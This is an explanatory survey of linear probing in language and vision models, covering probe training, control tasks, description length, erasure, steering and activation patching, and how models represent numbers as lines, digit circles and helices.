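# Linear probing of language and vision-language models for mathematical, logical and world-model reasoning

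## What a probe is and how it is trained

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on the internal values of an already trained neural network to predict a chosen property of the network's input. The network's own parameters stay frozen. If the probe predicts the property well on inputs outside its training set, the internal values carry information about that property. A linear probe computes each score as a weighted sum of those values plus a constant.

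Researchers have used probes to look for many kinds of information. Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for the state of an Othello board in a model trained only on lists of moves, and Hou and colleagues (2023) looked for the steps of a logical argument. Salin and colleagues (2022) and Tao and colleagues (2024) probed models that combine images with text, but they tested image-text understanding rather than mathematics or logic.

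### Inside a transformer

Almost every language model that researchers probe today is a transformer, a neural network with a stack of similar layers. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next token in a very large body of text. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and each layer then revises these vectors. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. A ten-token sentence in a 32-layer model has 320 hidden states, not counting the starting vectors.

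The layers revise by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running sum as the residual stream: a token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added to it. Within one layer,

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output.

The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe at layer 20 may still detect something layer 5 added. Components can pass information across layers and positions only through the residual stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. A probe on the residual stream therefore reads from the same source as all later components.

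Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a score for that token and every earlier one. To compute a score, it takes two vectors derived from the hidden states, multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and scales the total. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the sum of the transformed hidden states, each multiplied by its attention weight.

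The feed-forward block processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one set of weights per vocabulary entry and applies softmax again, which gives a probability for each possible next token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) that this matrix can itself be regarded as a probe whose classes are the vocabulary entries.

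### The recipe

To test whether a model's hidden states carry the sentiment of a sentence, for example, a researcher collects labelled sentences, say a thousand favourable and a thousand unfavourable, runs them through the frozen model, and saves the hidden state at one chosen layer and token. The last token is a common choice because a generative model has processed the whole sentence only when it reaches the end. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, for instance, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained probes that recover the subject, verb and object of short sentences from the hidden state of the full stop.

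The saved vectors and their labels form a dataset. The researcher trains a probe on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest, then repeats this with a new probe for each layer. This gives a curve of accuracy against layer depth.

For K classes, a linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b).

Here h is the hidden state with its d entries, W is a table of weights with K rows and d columns, and b is a list of K constants. Each row of W produces the score for one class. Fitting the probe means finding the W and b that make the cross-entropy as small as possible, which is the average of −log p for the correct class. With two classes only the difference between the two scores matters, and the formula shrinks to

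p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w is the difference between the two rows and b the difference between the two constants. A probe for a quantity, such as the size of a number in the text, drops the softmax, takes w·h + b itself as its prediction and usually minimises the squared error.

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, h = (1, 0.5), and the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. The score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, and the probability of "favourable" is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. If the sentence was favourable, training should raise this probability. With a step size of one, the standard update adds (1 − 0.73) = 0.27 times the hidden state to w, and 0.27 to b. This makes w about (2.27, −0.87) and b about −0.23. The same sentence now scores about 1.6, which gives a probability of 0.83. Training repeats such steps over all the examples until the loss stops falling.

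Even a linear probe needs to be tested on held-out examples. When hidden states have 4,096 entries, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 examples, including random labels, so high accuracy on the training examples is not evidence that the hidden states encode the property being probed.

Accuracy on new examples also has to be compared with a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, gives the example of a hypothetical score of 87.8. Whether that is high or low depends on the accuracy from always guessing the most common label, probing simple word vectors, or probing a copy of the network with random weights. It also depends on the probe and on the data used to train the probe and the original model, so the score doesn't measure the hidden state alone.

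Probes can be trained in the same way on models that take images. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, describe the usual design of these models, in which a small bridge module passes the image from a vision encoder to a language model as additional vectors. In their view, the main drawback of probing is that each new property requires labelled data and a separate classifier.

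### Where the name comes from

Alain and Bengio (2016) gave the probe its name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They probed image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once without influencing it. Belinkov traces the practice to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

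Alain and Bengio's clearest result comes from ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained a linear probe after each of its 16 main blocks to predict those classes. The error was 99% on the raw input, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. It fell at every block except one, where it rose by one percentage point. Some of this improvement may come from later probes having more inputs. Each probe received the average of each channel over the image's area, and the early blocks have 256 channels while the last have 2,048. But input size cannot explain all of the improvement, because the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six successive blocks that all have 1,024 channels.

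In these figures, the probes improve with depth even though no layer can add information about the photograph, since each one works only on what the previous layer passes on. This is possible because a linear probe measures how accessible the information is in a given layer, rather than whether it is present. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion, shown once as a photograph and once as a dump of the file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information as the photograph, but nobody could quickly find the lion in them.

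The same paper reports that in a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% through the random layers. A good probe score therefore does not prove that the network has learned the property. Later researchers added control tasks with arbitrary labels to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

### Why researchers prefer linear probes

One practical reason to use a linear probe is that fitting it is a convex problem, so a difference in probe results between two layers does not come from training that got stuck in a poor local minimum. Alain and Bengio avoided multi-layer probes because fitting them is not convex.

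The stronger reason to use a linear probe is its limited capacity. Suppose a hidden state recorded, in two separate entries, whether each of two numbers is odd, and nothing about their sum. A probe with several layers could compute whether the sum is odd, and the researcher might credit the model with a step that the probe had performed. A linear probe cannot perform this step, because no weighted sum of the two entries separates odd sums from even ones. Belinkov cites Pimentel and colleagues, who argue that the best estimate of how much information a hidden state holds comes from the most complex probe available. That is right for estimating information, but a researcher who wants to know what the model has already computed and made easily available to its next layer has better reason to use a linear probe.

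The weights w of a linear probe also give a direction in which moving the hidden state raises the score. In the worked example with the original weights, subtracting 0.4 times w from h gives (0.2, 0.9), which lowers the score from 1.0 to −1.0 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. Adding or subtracting a direction to change what a model does is called steering. Ferrando and colleagues report a case in which subtracting a sentiment direction from the residual stream was enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment. The simplest form of erasure removes the hidden state's component along w entirely. In the example, this leaves (0.4, 0.8), which scores −0.5. Every other hidden state would also score −0.5 after the same treatment, so this probe could no longer tell any two sentences apart.

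### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis underlies linear probing. It is the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. An often-cited early sign came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". However, the success rate on such analogies depended on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of them on the original kind of test but under 30% on a larger one.

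The hypothesis has a strong form, which covers all the features a network uses, and a weak form, which covers some. The strong form has counterexamples. Engels and colleagues found that the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A linear probe with seven rows can still tell the seven points apart, but no single direction represents "later in the week". Hardly any finding, however, could refute the weak form. Lee and colleagues propose limiting the claim to a named model, layer, feature and dataset, with a stated tolerance for error. A probing experiment can directly test this narrower claim and could refute it.

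If a hidden state were simply a sum of one vector per concept, it would be the same for the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1. Zhang and McCoy suggest that networks bind each item to its position before summing, and they derived working probe weights from a fitted structure of this kind without training a probe. In their small recurrent networks, linear probes decoded the items at some positions poorly, even though every network copied or reversed its sequences without error. Poor performance by a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing.

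In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the transformer's architecture explains why linear readout works even though much of the model's computation is non-linear. An attention head copies content from one token to another through a linear map, and the final step to the vocabulary is also linear. Any quantity that passes through such a map comes out as w·h, where h is the hidden state and w is fixed. For two sentences to deliver the same value, such as "France", their hidden states must agree along w, but they can differ in any direction orthogonal to it. The feature must therefore lie along the same direction in every sentence.

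To test the idea, Saurez and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its final linear map with a small non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In some other runs, the model still arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded.

The experiment supports the claim that a linear output step favours linear structure, at least in one small task. The theorem assumes that a feature is linearly decodable and derives what form it must then have, so it does not establish which features are linearly decodable. It also leaves out the computation of the attention weights, where hidden states multiply one another. Lee and colleagues note that the leading mathematical accounts of linear structure apply to the last layer, whereas probes tend to do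 best in the middle of the network. Nobody has yet explained this mismatch.

### Decodable and used

A property is decodable from a hidden state if a probe can predict it on new examples better than suitable baselines do. The model uses that information if changing it inside the model changes the output in the predicted way. A property can be decodable without being used, just as a parcel's label shows both the sender's address and the recipient's postcode, but the sorting machine uses only the postcode. Reading the label doesn't show which of the two determines where the parcel goes, but changing each one and checking whether the destination changes does.

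A probe alone cannot show whether a model uses a property, because the researcher trains the probe separately, after the model. Belinkov notes that the model's original task plays no further part once the hidden states have been saved. Testing for use requires an intervention. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers had found a direction that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held this direction at ten times its normal maximum and asked about the model's physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. This shows that the direction can drive the output, but measuring how much it contributes at ordinary strength in ordinary text requires less extreme interventions.

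## Early tests of what probe accuracy shows, from 2018

Even when a probe is highly accurate, it may have learned the task largely by itself, or the hidden states may carry a property that the model never uses. Researchers began to test both possibilities in 2018, mostly with parts of speech and other grammatical properties, because linguists had already labelled these in large collections of text.

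### Untrained networks and random labels

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed several language and translation models and an untrained network with random weights. All were LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a hidden state forward. With all the labelled sentences, the probe on the untrained network was only 3 percentage points less accurate at identifying parts of speech than the probe on the best trained model. With 1% of the labels, it was less accurate than the probe on every trained model, and even less accurate than giving each word its most common tag.

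Memorisation would explain both results. An untrained LSTM mixes neighbouring words into each hidden state in a random but consistent way. With enough examples, a probe can learn to recognise these words and memorise which tags go with them. To test this, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a hidden state. The probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one.

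Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure memorisation by probes. They probed ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

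A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real tags may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular remedy that switches off random entries during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

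On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the most accurate probes had hidden layers, even after tuning for selectivity. Hewitt and Liang conclude that simpler probes miss some of the information ELMo encodes about sentence structure.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, and it is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input. The probe was almost as accurate on an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors (96.3%) as on the second layer, but its selectivity there was only 20.6. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and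 Liang prefer to compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as Alain and Bengio had done.

Control tasks also have weaknesses. Pimentel and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English, whereas a control task gives it the same tag every time. The best solution to the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the task a poor imitation of real tagging. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that reads a property by prompting the model instead of training a separate classifier. Other tests had suggested that the method learned little by itself, but it scored 74.5% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison. Control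 accuracy also depends on the hidden states, because random tags are easier to learn from states that preserve each word's identity well.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) still used selectivity, tracking it for 12 properties at 19 points in the training of two Pythia language models. It also measured how sensitive the model's next-token loss was to changes along the probe's directions, compared with changes along a control probe's directions. For 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger, this sensitivity first peaked before selectivity rose most steeply. A property can thus affect the training loss before a probe detects it.

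### Description length

A probe that finds a simple pattern can have the same accuracy as one that memorises thousands of cases. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore measure the effort needed to reach that accuracy. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, the sender can transmit that label in −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.015 bits for 0.99.

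The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also cover the cost of obtaining it. In the simpler of two versions, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on these labels and use it to encode the next block. They retrain after each block, roughly doubling the data each time, until the receiver has every label. The total is

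description length = t₁ log₂ K + Σ (−log₂ p),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K the number of classes. The sum runs over all later labels, and each p comes from a probe that has seen only the earlier blocks. A pattern that a probe can pick up from a few examples soon makes the labels cheap. Arbitrary labels stay expensive for longer, because the probe must learn each new word separately.

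Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, before either LSTM layer, the probe was less accurate on the real tags (93.7%) than on the random ones (96.3%). But the description length was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302. At the first LSTM layer, the gap in description length was much wider, at 96 kilobits against 515. Across ten probe designs tested on the word vectors, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight, while ranking them by description length gave the right order for all ten.

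The second version of the method penalizes the probe's weights directly and prunes unnecessary units during training. At the first LSTM layer, the probe for the real tags started with 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers and kept 55 and 35. The probe for the random tags kept 272 and 260.

Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. When Voita and Titov randomized all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors, part-of-speech accuracy at the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. The word vectors alone needed 462 kilobits, so even random layers made the task easier by mixing in the surrounding words.

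### Wide random networks

In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, linear probes memorised less than larger probes because they had less capacity. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) extend the doubt about probe accuracy to the network being probed, because a wide enough network can supply the capacity that a linear probe lacks.

A linear probe can recover an object's position from the hidden state of a network that processes images, even if the network has random weights and has learned nothing about position. Each entry of the hidden state is then an arbitrary curved function of the image. A single entry may contain little information about position, but the probe can add up all the entries with any weights. Enough random functions can add up to almost any smooth function of the input, including position, just as waves of different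 frequencies can add up to almost any smooth curve.

The usual score for such a probe is R², the share of a quantity's variance that the predictions account for. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Reverse predictivity turns the prediction around and asks how well a linear map can predict the hidden state from the property:

reverse R² = 1 − (squared error in predicting the hidden states) / (total variance of the hidden states).

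For example, a hidden state might have 100 entries of equal variance, where two record an object's horizontal and vertical position and the other 98 are unrelated to its position. A linear probe can read the position perfectly, so the forward R² is 1. But the position explains the variance in only two of the 100 entries, so the reverse R² is 0.02.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation determined entirely by two numbers. They passed the numbers through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small network, which they either left random or trained to output the two numbers. With random weights, the forward R² was close to 1 once the network was about 100 units wide, so it no longer distinguished the random network from a trained one. The reverse R² of the random network levelled off at about 0.2. In networks 1,024 units wide, training raised the reverse R² to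 0.78, or to 0.99 with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Weight decay matters because a readout needs large weights to recover a number from a direction with little variance. The forward R² was 1.000 with and without weight decay.

Results for real vision models were less extreme. DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 entries per hidden state, gave a forward R² of 0.88 for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. The same architecture with random weights reached 0.33, or 0.66 with better tuning of the probe, so random features did not match trained ones at this width. The reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one. Applying the probes to scenes in a different visual style lowered the correlation between predicted and true positions from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model, and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the random one.

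All of this evidence comes from simulations and vision models, and the paper leaves language models to future work. A reverse R² can also be low because a network represents many things at once and can devote only a small share of its variance to each, or because a property is encoded along a curve. Probes decoded positions more accurately from larger DINOv3 models, but the reverse R² for positions was lower. The measure therefore shows whether a property dominates the hidden states, but a direction with little variance can still determine the output if later layers give it large weights.

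### Properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, addressed the second doubt by training models on data in which a chosen property could not help with the task. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. From a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in this subset, so it could not help a model solve the task. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large samples with mixed tenses.

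They then froze the models and trained probes to distinguish past from present tense in new sentences. For an LSTM that averages its hidden states over the sentence, probe accuracy was 82.8% when the LSTM had been trained on past-tense pairs alone and 82.9% when it had been trained on mixed pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The corresponding figures for whether the subject was singular or plural were 78.8% and 79.5%. The probes could not have succeeded by memorising words, because the words that revealed the property in the training set did not appear in the test set.

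Most of the information came from word vectors that other researchers had trained on large bodies of text. When the models started from random word vectors, tense accuracy fell to about 63%, still above chance, with or without variation in tense. In a further experiment with artificial strings, the task depended only on the first letters, and the researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe detected the c with accuracy well above chance. Shrinking the hidden states made the c harder to detect but left accuracy on the main task unchanged. This suggests that a network with spare capacity passes along information its task doesn't require.

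These experiments show that a probe can accurately predict a property even when the task doesn't require it. They are less informative about large language models, which learn by predicting words, because representing tense helps with that task. To find out whether a particular model uses a property, researchers have to change the model's hidden states.

### Erasing a property

Erasure removes from a hidden state the directions from which a probe can read a property. For one direction w, the calculation is

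h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

In the previous section's example, this subtracts 0.3 times w = (2, −1) from h = (1, 0.5), leaving (0.4, 0.8), whose dot product with w is 0.

A new probe may still find the property along another direction. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore train a linear classifier, remove its directions, train another on what remains, and continue until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common label. They call this iterative nullspace projection. It can remove much of the representation. In the two-entry example, a second round would remove the only remaining direction. It also removes only the information that a linear classifier can use. When they erased gender from a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a classifier with a hidden layer still reached 85%.

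In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this procedure to test whether BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides, uses grammatical properties to make its predictions. They erased a grammatical property from BERT's last layer and measured how well it could still predict the words. Removing any large set of directions makes predictions worse, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input.

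| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Always guessing the most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
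| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT's predictions clearly depended on parts of speech, since erasing the 12-class version lowered accuracy by 28 points more than removing random directions did. Phrase boundaries were also easy to decode, but erasing them did not lower accuracy, so the last step of prediction did not depend on them. The role of grammatical relations is harder to judge because erasing them removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy almost as much.

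Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure (0.085 on a scale from −1 to 1). That correlation is based on only six properties, too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence, since one clear case is enough to show that a decodable property can be unnecessary at a given layer.

The researchers repeated the experiment with each target word hidden, as in BERT's original training. Erasing the 12-class parts of speech lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%, compared with 55% for random removal. Accuracy fell most for grammatical words. It dropped from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Erasure did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes identified parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers. So the layer with the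 best probe score is not always the one where the information matters most.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares iterative projection with two newer, more precise erasure methods. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the classes' average hidden states, and LEACE is designed to make the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the property. With iterative projection, random removal did more damage than erasing the property in two of three cases, which would suggest that the model did not use the property. This did not happen with either newer method.

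### Steering and activation patching

Steering adds a direction to a hidden state instead of removing it:

h′ = h + αw,

where α sets the strength. The previous section's example used α = −0.4. If the model uses this direction, its output should shift accordingly.

Belinkov describes an early experiment from 2018 that is related to steering. Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to read from an LSTM language model whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. They then adjusted the hidden states along the probe's gradient, the direction in which its prediction improves fastest. For a linear probe with two classes, this direction is a multiple of w. The change had little effect on ordinary text, but it helped the model on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can find features that a model uses. This is consistent with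 Elazar and colleagues' results, which show only that probes do not always find such features.

Activation patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, overwrites a model's internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the hidden states from the first prompt, then runs the second and replaces the hidden state at one layer and token with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that hidden state carried information that can change the answer. If the answer stays "Rome", the relevant information lay elsewhere. Researchers usually repeat the test across many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts.

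Patching a whole hidden state doesn't show which of its properties caused the effect, whereas erasure and steering act on chosen directions. All three methods can mislead, and experiments from 2025 onwards have examined how.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines probes with patching. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, will succeed. Hidden states from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the success labels among hidden states at the same position and trained new probes on them. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls'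 by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

### Belinkov's review

Belinkov reviewed the early criticisms and concluded that a probe with good controls can support relative claims about the quality of a model's hidden states, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another, but that no probe can support absolute ones. How easily a property can be extracted may also be related to whether the model uses it. Lovering and colleagues, whom Belinkov cites, found that models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property if it had a short description length.

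Belinkov's review recommends measuring a probe's complexity to learn how easily a property can be extracted, and intervening to learn whether the model uses it. Control tasks suit properties of single words because they give a word the same arbitrary label each time it appears. For properties of whole sentences, Belinkov recommends control datasets like those of Ravichander and colleagues, in which the property never varies. Another option is to avoid training a probe, for example by inferring a sentence's structure directly from attention weights. The result then can't come from something a probe learned, but it still doesn't show whether the model uses that structure.

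## Numbers and arithmetic, from 2019

Arithmetic suits the kind of testing that Belinkov recommends because researchers can generate as many examples with known answers as they need, then change the model's internal representation of a number and check whether its answer changes to match. Since 2019, researchers have decoded numbers from hidden states as positions on a line, as separate digits and as sets of waves, but they still disagree about how models compute with them.

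### Numbers in word vectors

Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, studied a question-answering model that scored 89 out of 100 on questions that compare two quantities, but only 49 on the test questions as a whole. Its training didn't specify how large any number was, so they suspected that this information came from its word vectors. To check, they trained probes to predict a number's value from its vector, using 80% of the integers from 0 to 999 for training and the rest for testing.

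With linear regression, the typical error was 22 for ELMo, 64 for BERT and 23 for GloVe, a popular set of word vectors. For random vectors it was 275, close to the error from always guessing the average. A probe with three layers lowered the errors for GloVe and ELMo to about 14, but its error was even lower, at 10, on an untrained network that processes a number character by character. A number's digits determine its value, and the untrained network's output preserves enough information about them for a probe to predict the value. Success on ELMo, which also processes characters, is therefore weak evidence that ELMo learned about magnitude in training. GloVe has a separate vector for each number and doesn't use the digits, so its information must come from the texts in which the numbers appear.

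The probes worked only on numbers within their training range. On GloVe vectors, a probe picked the largest of five numbers below 100 with 90% accuracy. When Wallace and colleagues trained it on numbers up to 150 and tested it on 151 to 160, accuracy was 19%, no better than guessing.

### A line for the value

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, took the question to large language models. They gave LLaMA-2 (in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B 9,000 addition problems, with equal shares of numbers from two to ten digits long. Their probe is a linear regressor that predicts the logarithm of a number x. It finds the w and b that minimise

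Σ (log₂ x − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where the last term penalises large weights. For x = 47, the target is about 5.55.

R² was high at every layer, but the numbers in this dataset differ so much in length that a probe that detected only the digit count would score about 0.99. At the first layer of LLaMA-2 7B, numbers of the same length received nearly the same prediction. By layer 10, the predictions followed the values closely. Zhu and colleagues also trained control probes to predict random numbers of the same length as the real ones. These probes did worse, so the hidden states encode more than length. Still, fewer than half of the predictions at any layer were within 1% of the true number. A probe with a hidden layer had no clear advantage.

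### Circles for the digits

The mistakes that models make in addition suggest that they represent numbers as separate digits rather than as a single imprecise value. If a model adding 132, 238, 324 and 139 had a slightly noisy value for the sum, 833, it should miss by a little and answer 831 or 834. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) found that errors such as 823 or 633 are more likely. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had just one wrong digit.

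They therefore trained a separate probe for each digit. It maps the hidden state to a point on a circle, where the ten digits sit 36° apart:

circle(t) = (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)).

Training finds the two-row matrix P that minimises Σ ‖Ph − circle(t)‖², where t is the true digit. The angle of Ph then gives the predicted digit, and computing this angle is the probe's only nonlinear step.

On held-out numbers up to 2,000, the probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. When Levy and Geva trained probes to recover the same numbers' digits in other bases, accuracy was usually below 20%, though base 5 did better. A probe that represented the whole number on a single circle was less than 1% accurate. The other bases are a good control because a probe that could calculate the digits itself should do about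 as well in base 9 as in base 10. The Llama result is more surprising because Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, while Mistral receives the digits separately.

### Waves and a helix

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for structure without training a probe. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) to add numbers up to 260. It reached 99.74% accuracy on new problems. They then multiplied the output of each attention and feed-forward block by the model's final vocabulary matrix to see how much the block raises or lowers the score of each possible answer.

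For 15 + 93 = 108, one feed-forward block raised the scores of all even numbers, while many others raised the scores of numbers close to 108. A Fourier transform, which splits a list of values into waves of different lengths, showed the same two kinds of pattern across the test set. Long waves marked the answer's approximate size. Short waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, marked its remainders, such as whether it is odd or even, and these identify the exact number within that range.

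The short waves were already present in the number vectors of several pre-trained models. They were absent from a GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues trained on addition alone, which reached 94.44% accuracy on addition. A smaller GPT-2 reached 53.95% when trained from scratch and 100% when it started with pre-trained word vectors. Training on addition can also produce such structure. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes circular probes that predict a number's last digit from the number vectors of models trained on addition. The probes were 84% accurate on models trained on nine-digit sums and 11% accurate on models trained on three-digit sums, where guessing gives 10%.

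Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the waves with a line. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the hidden state of a number a as

h(a) ≈ C · B(a),

where B(a) lists a itself and the pair cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. That makes nine functions, and linear regression finds the matrix C. With a single period, the points would go round a circle while moving along a line, which traces a helix. As with reverse R², the fit predicts the hidden state from the number.

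### The number 47 in each form

For a = 47, the nine functions have these values:

| Part of the helix | Value | Angle | Property of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 47 | – | Size |
| Period 2 | (−1, 0) | 180° | Odd |
| Period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | 144° | Remainder 2 when divided by 5 |
| Period 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | 252° | Last digit 7 |
| Period 100 | (−0.98, 0.19) | 169.2° | Nearly halfway from 0 to 100 |

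If a hidden state contained exactly this helix, a linear regressor could read the value from the line, and Levy and Geva's probe for the last digit could use the circle with period 10, which is the same circle the probe is trained to predict.

A probe could find the tens digit here even though the model stores no separate circle for it. The target for a tens digit of 4 is 144°, and the circle with period 100 places the numbers from 40 to 49 between 144° and 176.4°. If the probe rotates the circle back by 16.2°, the average difference, every number is within 16.2° of the correct target. The boundary with the next digit is 18° from the target, so the probe would decode the tens digit correctly. Probes can thus decode a value line, digit circles and a helix from the same hidden state, and success with any one of them alone does not establish which description is right.

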